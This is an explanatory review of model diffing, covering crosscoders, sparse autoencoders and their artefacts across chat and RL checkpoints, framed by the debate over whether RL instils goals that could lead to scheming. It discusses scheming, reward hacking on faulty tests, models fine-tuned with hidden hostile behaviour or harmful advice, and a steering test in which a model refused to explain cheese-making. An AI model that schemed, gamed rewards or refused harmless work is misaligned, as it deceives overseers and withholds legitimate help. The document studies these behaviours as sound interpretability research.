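# Comparing goal-related features across reinforcement-learning checkpoints with crosscoders and model diffing

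## The question, and the background needed to follow it

Model diffing is the study of what changes inside a neural network between two versions. With large language models, the two versions are usually checkpoints, which are copies that developers saved at different points in training. Much of the recent interest is in what reinforcement learning (RL) changes. In RL, a model produces answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use RL to train models to write code that passes tests, solve mathematics problems, call tools such as search engines, and hold conversations that users rate well.

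Interpretability researchers describe a model's internals in terms of features. A feature (some papers say "latent") is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Python code or an expression of doubt. RL alters some features and not others, and the question is whether it alters the same ones on coding, mathematics, tool use and conversation. For example, a model might have a feature that responds when a solution contains a mistake. RL might strengthen that feature only on coding problems, or on all four kinds of task. In the second case, removing the feature might change the model's behaviour on all four.

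This matters because many arguments about dangerous AI assume that training gives a system a goal, something it pursues from one situation to the next. The best-known danger of this kind is scheming, where a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves a plan to gain power later. If RL leaves behind one objective that guides behaviour everywhere, some trace of it ought to turn up inside the model on many kinds of task. If RL leaves behind a collection of separate habits, the changes should look more scattered. (Whether features that recur across tasks would be good evidence of a goal is a further problem, and a hard one.)

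### The dispute over whether models have goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) is among the fullest statements of the worry. Carlsmith considered a model trained by roughly the methods of 2023 on long, varied real-world tasks. If such a model were coherently goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than human level, he put the probability of scheming at about 25%. A good part of that estimate rests on a counting argument. *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model* illustrates the argument with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins.

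A model could score well in that training by valuing gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because scoring well now would help it keep that goal from being trained away and act on it later. So "more" of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) should produce a schemer.

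Carlsmith does not fully accept that last step. It assumes that SGD picks evenly among individual models, but SGD may favour one whole class of them, much as a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose it even where Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one. Selection can also be strong enough to overcome a huge difference in numbers. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the field, a hundred extra steps would cancel the advantage, and that is few in a large training run. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a looser version of the argument, which says that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal".

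Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody in which a network learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 examples, and the share that gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Networks trained this way do generalise, although counting implies that they should fail on new problems. Counting possible outcomes is therefore weak evidence about what SGD finds, unless one already has grounds to think SGD is equally likely to find each of them.

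Belrose and Pope's other objection bears directly on model internals. A defender might count goals instead of functions, on the ground that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view of goals goal realism, and reply that it assumes a "goal slot", a part of the system that holds the goal and is separate from an engine that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. They argue instead for goal reductionism, the view that a model learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics" and that talk of its goal summarises the resulting behaviour. They argue this partly on the ground that an engine that could serve any goal has to carry information that is useless for the current one, and cannot take the shortcuts that a specialised system can.

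Belrose and Pope also argue that a system need not pursue an objective explicitly represented inside it. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for many operation plans, use a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest odds. Given more and more plans to choose from, it will find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators. If this is right, a researcher who found a feature that plainly encoded an objective would still have to show how it affects behaviour. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Comparing this with Carlsmith's 25% is a little misleading, since his figure assumes a coherently goal-directed model, which is much of what they dispute.

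Carlsmith's report had raised the same doubt about the slot. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls a system clean if its cognition divides into a goal and a goal-pursuing engine, and messy if its apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. The difference is one of degree, and Carlsmith suspects humans fall somewhere in the middle. People can take up an arbitrary task and reason about how to do it, but they also reach for cookies when they walk past the jar. Training on varied environments pushes systems towards explicit reasoning, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations pushes them towards rules of thumb, like those of a bond trader whose instincts would fail in another market.

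Messiness makes it harder for training to produce a schemer. SGD might turn a harmless model into a schemer with a small edit to the slot that holds its goals if the system is clean, but it would have to rework tastes, habits and patterns of attention throughout a messy one. A messy schemer might also do its training tasks worse than a model that simply likes them, just as an animal-rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for charity would probably work less efficiently than someone who enjoys the job. Messiness doesn't make a system safe, though, since humans are messy and many of them seek power.

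The two distinctions are easy to confuse. The distinction between clean and messy is about how a mechanism is organized, which experiments on features can test fairly directly. Goal realism and goal reductionism differ over what a goal is. Carlsmith would count a tangle of heuristics as messy goal-directedness if it reliably steered towards one outcome in new situations, but Belrose and Pope could still call the goal a summary.

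In the comments on their post, Steven Byrnes objected that counting and simplicity are the same argument, because a simple specification leaves more of the network free to vary, so more networks implement it. Weighted in this way, counting predicts that networks generalise, and the parody about addition fails. Another commenter asked what counting still added once simplicity set the weights, and brought up a video-game experiment. An RL agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right edge of the level learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes, the problem went away, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

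John Wentworth's reply defended the goal slot itself with an argument from compression, given in full in his earlier essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). The essay defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan. Wentworth argues that a solution needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free, so it occupies a larger region of parameter space and SGD is more likely to land there. He adds that if the training problems vary widely, a compact solution will use a few general pieces instead of many specialised ones. Search is a very general piece because it can call itself. For example, part of planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle is planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento by the same method. A process that accepts a new target at every call has something very like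 a goal slot.

How well this fits language models is unclear. Ivan Vendrov commented on the essay that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice performance dropped badly after about twofold. Wentworth also doubted that internal search is the compact solution in current architectures, and thought the case against goal realism was probably mostly true of language models. Belrose and Pope had noted that training a whole network end to end usually works better than assembling it from separate modules, but Wentworth replied that the result can still be modular, as organisms are even though evolution trained them end to end.

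The argument continued in May 2026 with the post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which compares such counting to Bertrand's paradox. In that paradox, the chance that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one chooses the chord. One commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling goals, and the poster replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Such exchanges seem unlikely to end without evidence about what training actually produces.

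### Stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and the studies compared in later sections take their checkpoints from different stages. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the base model to reproduce example answers, which makes it more like an assistant.

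In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better. Developers can train a reward model to predict those judgements and run RL against its scores, which is called RL from human feedback, or they can train the model on the comparisons directly. In RL with checkable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. Real training often mixes the two kinds of reward. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that aims only to write correct code gets less reward than one that also satisfies the wrong tests.

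A common algorithm for this last stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the current model writes a group of answers. A checker gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm computes how far that reward lies from the group's average:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

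Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of the correct answers somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less so. It caps the size of each step, and in the original version a penalty also keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

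If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO can therefore only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. Mallen similarly argues that, in RL generally, many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. Even before any experiment, this gives some reason to expect RL to strengthen existing features more often than it creates new ones.

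### Features, and how researchers test them

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token it reads. Each layer adds to this list. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes the new list as the old one, plus the output of a small network that works on that position alone, plus the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The activations that most of these studies examine are the contents of the stream at a given layer.

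A single number in the stream rarely means anything by itself. The working assumption, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, is that networks represent concepts as approximately linear directions, and that they pack more of these directions into the stream than it has dimensions. The packing is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo it. It is a small network that takes an activation x and computes

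f = ReLU(E·x + b), then x̂ = D·f + c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry states how active one feature is. Each column of D is the direction belonging to that feature, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the active ones. In a standard version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity in f, so that a few features out of many thousands have to account for any one activation. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label. The label is an interpretation, and a wrong one is easy to miss.

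An SAE also describes only the model it was fitted to. SAEs fitted separately to two checkpoints don't show which features in one correspond to which features in the other. Crosscoders are meant to solve this problem by training one dictionary on several models at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses them to follow features through pretraining, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare tuned models with their base.

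A feature can be active without affecting the model's output, so researchers test its effect by changing the activations. In an ablation, they remove the feature's contribution and run the rest of the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* ablates features on prompts with one correct and one wrong next token, and measures each feature's indirect effect as the change in a score that compares the two tokens. In steering, researchers add the feature's direction to the activations. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features that strongly affect whether a reasoning model writes "wait", then steers them to see how the model's reasoning changes.

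Both tests can mislead. For example, Sen Sharma and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, and found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the sub-task the model is about to start. When they copied that output from a Python context into a C++ one (a technique called activation patching), the model carried out the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. Yet when they blocked those 122 heads from attending to the instructions, the model still did the sub-tasks about as well as before, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. Other heads could evidently take over, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the ablated part had no role.

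The experiment is also about as close as anyone has come to seeing a goal slot in a language model, because the encoding specifies what to do but not how. But the prompt fills this slot anew for each task, and the study does not look for a lasting objective that RL put there. There is also no established method that reliably attributes goals to such systems, an observation from which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts.

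Papers in this area use the word "shared" in two ways. A feature is shared between models if both checkpoints being compared use it. It is shared across tasks if training changes it, or it affects behaviour, on several kinds of task. A feature for carrying digits may be present before and after RL but matter only for arithmetic, which makes it shared between models but not across tasks. Another feature might be absent from the base model, appear during RL, and then affect behaviour on code, mathematics and conversation.

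RL can introduce a new feature or strengthen an existing one. A feature is new if the earlier checkpoint had no usable counterpart. An existing feature is strengthened if it becomes active more often or more intensely, activates in new contexts, or gains more influence over the output. This distinction depends on the dictionary used to find features, because a feature too weak for it to detect in the earlier checkpoint will look new in the later one.

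### What each view would lead one to expect

Suppose researchers had a series of checkpoints from one RL run that mixed coding, mathematics, tool use and conversation. If the run were building a clean goal, one represented separately from the skills used to pursue it, a small group of features should grow together on all four kinds of task. Ablating those features should weaken the model's pursuit of the objective on every kind of task but leave its skills mostly intact. However, if pretraining had already built the general machinery for pursuing goals, RL might only have to change which goal that machinery pursues, and the difference between checkpoints could be very small.

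On the messy or reductionist picture, training on each kind of task should mostly change features specific to that task, and ablating the features that grew during training on coding should mostly damage coding. Some overlap would not be surprising, because all four tasks require following instructions and noticing mistakes, and training reinforces a heuristic wherever it helps.

Mallen's essay suggests something in between. It starts from the principle that patterns of computation gain influence when the behaviour they cause is selected. Varied training then favours general motivations, because they keep working in situations for which the model has no tailored habit. But if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, one motivation for each kind could be enough. If the same holds for features, the overlap would follow the type of reward rather than the subject. Features for code and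 mathematics, which programs check, would change together, while those for conversation, which a reward model scores, would change separately. Applying the idea to features goes beyond the essay, in which Mallen uses "motivation" as a model of behaviour and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the network.

Neither side appears to have published a prediction of what proportion of changed features should recur across tasks if goal realism is true, or if it is false. The 25% and the 0.1% are estimates about scheming. So if a third of the features that RL strengthened on coding also grew stronger on mathematics, either side could say it had expected that result. Carlsmith remarks in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* that a lot of thinking about goal-directedness is "still pretty hazy".

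## Chat tuning: how a crosscoder compares two models, and how it can mislead

Chat tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, was the first change that researchers studied with a crosscoder. Several studies of RL have since used versions of the same tool, so its faults matter for them too. The main fault is that the original crosscoder lists many features as new in the tuned model when the base model already had them. Without a correction, it would overstate how many new features any kind of training adds.

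### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the tool at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To compare two models, a researcher runs the same text through both and records their activations at the same layer and token. Call these x_base and x_tuned. A joint encoder reads both and computes a single list of feature activations:

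f = ReLU(E_base·x_base + E_tuned·x_tuned + b)

Two decoders, one per model, then use that list to rebuild the two activations:

x̂_base = D_base·f + c_base, and x̂_tuned = D_tuned·f + c_tuned

Each feature has one strength on a given token but two directions, d_base and d_tuned. Suppose a feature for Python code is active at strength 3. The crosscoder adds 3·d_base to its reconstruction of the base model and 3·d_tuned to its reconstruction of the tuned one. If the base model has nothing corresponding to the feature, d_base should end up with length zero, because anything longer would make the base reconstruction worse.

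As with an SAE, training minimises reconstruction error, here for both models, plus a penalty on feature activity:

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_tuned − x̂_tuned‖² + λ × (the sum over all features of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖))

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, f in the last term is one feature's activation, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Researchers call this an L1 penalty because it grows in direct proportion to the activation.

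This is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, except that its penalty adds the two decoder lengths instead of using the length of the combined vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_tuned‖²). If a feature's tuned decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.1, cutting the base decoder to zero lowers the combined length only from 1.005 to 1, but it lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. The drop is about twenty times larger with the sum, so training pushes much harder towards removing the short decoder. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum for finding features that belong to one model, although a crosscoder trained with the combined length reconstructs activations more efficiently.

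After training, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = ‖d_tuned‖ ÷ (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A value near 0 means that only the base decoder uses the feature, 0.5 means that both use it equally, and a value near 1 means that only the tuned decoder does.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, and the two models shared nearly all the rest. For almost all the shared features, the directions in the two models were closely aligned, which suggests that tuning preserved the concept and its function. In a few thousand cases the directions were unrelated or opposed, perhaps because the tuned model used an old concept in a new way.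 The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features, and they presented the work as preliminary.

The three groups also appeared in an open model. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on Google's Gemma-2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and on its chat-tuned version. They found about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. One of the chat features seemed to respond at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that chat tuning created a few hundred features and erased a few dozen.

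### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, doubted that reading. They repeated the experiment on the same two Gemma models with a larger dictionary of 73,728 features, and counted a feature as chat-only if its base decoder was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder. (Their scale is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by the longer one, so their cut-off of 0.9 is about 0.83 on the scale above.) The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, 1,437 base-only features and 53,569 with similar decoders in both models. Most of the chat-only features turned out to be artefacts, which the L1 penalty can produce in two ways.

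In complete shrinkage, the penalty eliminates a decoder that the base model had some use for. Take a feature that is active at strength 1. An accurate reconstruction needs a decoder of length 0.1 for the base model and 1.0 for the tuned model, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. Because the loss adds the two lengths, training can settle each decoder on its own. For a model that needs a length of a, it looks for the actual length d that minimises

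(a − d)² + 0.2d

The slope of this expression is −2(a − d) + 0.2, which is zero at d = a − 0.1. The tuned decoder therefore has a length of 0.9, and the base decoder has a length of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The feature's relative decoder norm is 0.9 ÷ (0 + 0.9) = 1, so it is labeled tuned-only even though both models use it and the tuned model's true share is 1.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91.

With a penalty on the combined length, both decoders would have shrunk in proportion, to about 0.09 and 0.90, and the share would have stayed at 0.91. Penalizing the two lengths separately therefore helps to separate the two models' features, but some of the resulting separation is an artifact of the penalty.

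With a larger penalty, features that the base model uses more strongly can also lose their base decoder. At a penalty of 0.6, training takes 0.3 off each decoder, and a feature that the base model uses at almost a third of the tuned model's strength ends up with no base decoder. Such a feature is harder to treat as tuned-only than one that the tuned model uses ten times as strongly as the base model. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three tidy groups are an artefact of the loss.

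In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent requests for recipes in the same way, with decoders of length 1, and the concept is active at strength 1. A single feature shared by both models adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that switch on together add 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so their total loss is the same.

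The problem is worse if the concept is active on overlapping but different texts in the two models. An accurate description would need three features: one for texts where the concept is active in both models, one for texts where it is active only in the chat model, and one for texts where it is active only in the base model. The crosscoder can reach the same loss with just a base-only and a chat-only feature, which takes up one less place in its dictionary.

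Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Such pairs suggest that the two models encode a concept similarly but use it in different contexts. If so, training redeployed an existing feature rather than creating one, yet the L1 crosscoder lists the chat-only feature in each pair as new.

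### Testing the labels with latent scaling

To find out which features were false, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. They take the direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and compute how much of it would best explain what goes on in the base model. Formally, they find the number β that minimises

the sum over tokens of ‖β·f·d_tuned − y‖²

where y is the activation they are trying to explain. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. In a simplified case, where the feature is either on or off and its direction has length 1, β equals the strength of the concept in y multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is active. For instance, a concept that is present at strength 0.5 on 40% of those tokens gives a β of 0.2.

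The method computes β for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Shrinkage and decoupling would both raise this ratio, so the method uses two versions of it to distinguish shrinkage from decoupling.

The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to rebuild, after leaving out the tested feature's contribution. If shrinkage has removed a useful base decoder, the concept remains in the base model's error and the ratio will be high. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder does rebuild, and will be high if other base features already carry the concept, as happens in decoupling. A feature counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

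These thresholds are a matter of judgement. In the shrinkage example, the base model's error would contain 0.1 of the feature and the tuned model's would contain 1.0, so the error ratio would be 0.1 and the feature would pass. At the higher penalty, the feature that the base model uses at 0.3 would have a ratio of 0.3 and fail. So "chat-specific" here means absent or nearly absent from the base model. A threshold of zero would make little sense, because superposition makes even unrelated features overlap a little.

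The L1 crosscoder did badly on this test. Its chat-only features had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of features shared between models. In the main count, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features (67.1%) had a scaling ratio above 0.6. The worst-affected features were also the hardest to interpret, which may partly explain why so many of the model-specific features in Claude 3 Sonnet made no sense. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently showed the same faults.

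### Counting features instead of penalising them

The repair uses a rule from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Each token gets k active features on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in the batch. The crosscoder version ranks feature activations after multiplying each one by the sum of that feature's decoder lengths.

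This rule limits how many features can be active but does not penalise decoder length. In the shrinkage example, training now minimises only (a − d)², so the decoders come out at 0.1 and 1.0, preserving the true share. The rule also discourages decoupling, because two features that switch on together take up two of the available places instead of one.

With the BatchTopK rule, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of these was false. Minder and colleagues then ran both kinds of crosscoder on four more pairs of models:

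| Models compared | Tuned-only features, L1 | False, L1 | Tuned-only features, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama-3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma-2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
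| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder was least reliable where training had changed the model least, and nearly all the features it classified as new on the RL pair were false positives. A zero in the BatchTopK columns means that no feature passed the norm cut-off, but training may still have changed the model.

That cut-off is probably too strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its features had scaling ratios below 0.2, more than twice the 134 that passed the cut-off, whereas the L1 crosscoder had only 13 such features. Under BatchTopK, the relative decoder norm correlates with the two ratios at 0.73 and 0.87, so it's a reasonable guide to which features are most specific to the chat model, but it's a poor way to count them.

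BatchTopK also favours features shared between models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but decoupling returned and the number of genuine chat-only features did not rise.

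### What chat tuning added to Gemma

The 134 surviving features are less than 0.2% of the dictionary, while about 85% of the dictionary's features have similar decoder lengths in both models. Many of the 134 are easy to interpret. Some activate when the user has stated something false, left out necessary information, made a joke or asked for a summary. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 when the user asked "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?"

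Several other features concern narrow aspects of refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another doesn't activate on the bomb question but does activate on a user who dislikes French people. A third activates after the model has already refused.

To test whether the refusal features affect the chat model's responses, Minder and colleagues added them to its activations while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model refused to explain cheese-making at home, citing its complexity and the need for safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times its usual maximum strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then went on to talk about making cheese, so the features clearly affect how an answer begins but don't control all of it.

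In a broader test, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models the features account for. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the features capture what chat tuning changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

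The test used 512 chats. Adding all the crosscoder's features removed 59% of the distance between the two models over whole responses, and 78% over nine tokens at the start, where the models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK versions did almost equally well, so both had captured similar information. They differed in whether the relative decoder norm could locate that information.

This comparison used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, split in half. At the start of responses, the top half removed 50% of the distance and the bottom half removed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than the rest. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead brought them almost level with BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found real differences, but its relative norms didn't separate them from false ones. But the top half contains 1,588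 features, so this result doesn't show what the 134 most specific ones can do by themselves.

Much of the difference between the models is also at the template tokens, the markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone, they closed the gap at least as well as with the top half of the features. A feature that is active at the start of every reply will appear in conversations about any subject, so its presence in chats about both code and medicine might only reflect the format.

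The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over whole responses that part carried about as much of the behavioural difference between the models as the part it did reconstruct. This led Dumas, Minder and Nanda, in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), to try a simpler method: they subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an SAE on the result. This "diff-SAE" recovered 88% of the behavioural difference, against about 60% for the crosscoder, and they now doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool.

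The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that chat tuning created from an existing one that has become active in new contexts. Minder and colleagues list this among their main limitations, along with having studied only the middle layers of small models. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which features RL creates and which it only strengthens. Passing every test described so far shows only that a feature is specific to the tuned model's activations on the sampled text.

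### Repairs for crowded dictionaries and small changes

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported another problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). Model-specific features were active about ten times as often as features shared between models, and many responded to several unrelated things. To find out why, the researchers made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The model-specific features were active about as often as the shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but became noticeably more active when it had 1,024 places for 700.

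This happens because features compete for places in the dictionary. A feature that serves both models incurs the penalty twice, but it also reduces the error for both, so its net benefit is double that of a comparable feature serving one model. When places are scarce, a model-specific feature can get one only by covering several things at once. Places are normally scarce, because real language models have far more features than any dictionary has places.

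Mishra-Sharma and colleagues responded by reserving about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for what the two models share. Each reserved feature has the same decoder in both models and a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual size, so it can be active often and absorb much of the common structure. This reduces competition among the remaining features. In a comparison of a base model with a version tuned only to be helpful, most of the model-specific features now had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a second comparison, with a model trained to have a hidden hostile behaviour, about 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

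The designated features address crowding, but the L1 penalty still applies to the other 240,000, so shrinkage and decoupling could persist among them. One sign of this is that the two models still had nearly equal numbers of model-specific features, often with similar meanings. In further simulations, the researchers could reproduce this symmetry by giving both models the same features but making some of them rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder then represented each of those features as a matching pair, one for each model, much as in latent decoupling.

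Narrow fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on one small subject, presents a harder case. The change may affect only a few tokens, so a feature that describes it does little to reduce the overall error and seldom wins a place among the most active. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, tackles this by making the difference between the models a target in its own right. It uses the BatchTopK rule, sets aside 20% of the dictionary for features shared between models, and adds this term to the loss:

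‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)·f_other‖²

where f_other contains only the activations of the remaining 80%. Those features therefore have to predict how the two activations differ, and the set-aside ones can't do it for them. The training text also includes prompts answered by the base model and prompts answered by the tuned one. Both models read both kinds of answer, which makes the effects of tuning more visible.

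The researchers tried the method on ten models that had each received some odd trait. One believed false baking advice, one gave riddling hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and several gave harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sporting tips. For each model they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and looked at the text that activated them most. At least one feature could be tied to the trait in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated features managed six, and plain BatchTopK versions managed four or five. (The paper's list and its count disagree for one of them.)

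One control compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This is some evidence that the method doesn't invent differences, but it doesn't test for the subtler error of calling an old feature new. The results behind the score of ten out of ten also varied. For the last trait, a fondness for cats that the model had picked up from number sequences, steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about preferences. The Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no sparse dictionary, did about as well overall and better on the cat trait.

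The base-model results are more relevant to RL. Before fine-tuning gave it the baking trait, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. When the researchers steered it with the feature they had found, it agreed with the false claim. Features from the harmful-advice models likewise produced harmful advice in models that had never had that training. A feature can therefore have a high relative decoder norm even if the earlier checkpoint can already act on the same direction once something activates it.

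Other variants restrict in advance which features each model may use. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues applied to RL in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026). *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* extends the comparison to three models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) combines designated features (6% of the dictionary) with cut-offs fitted to the observed spread of relative norms. It then sorts the features shared between models by whether tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected them. The original crosscoder's three-way split would have grouped all four kinds together as features that both models use.

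## Sleeper agents and pretraining: following one feature through several checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints shows how the end of training differs from the start, but not what happened in between. A feature might grow steadily, appear suddenly, or help the model for a while and then disappear before training ends. Researchers need several checkpoints to tell these histories apart, and a way to recognise the same feature in each. They developed the methods for doing this outside RL, by studying models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger and models undergoing ordinary pretraining.

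### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

SAEs fitted separately to each checkpoint list their features in an arbitrary order, so feature 512 in one doesn't correspond to feature 512 in another. Researchers therefore pair features by direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

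Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this where there was no real difference to find. They trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, an open model with many published checkpoints, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. By this method, two identical checkpoints would seem to differ in more than half of their features.

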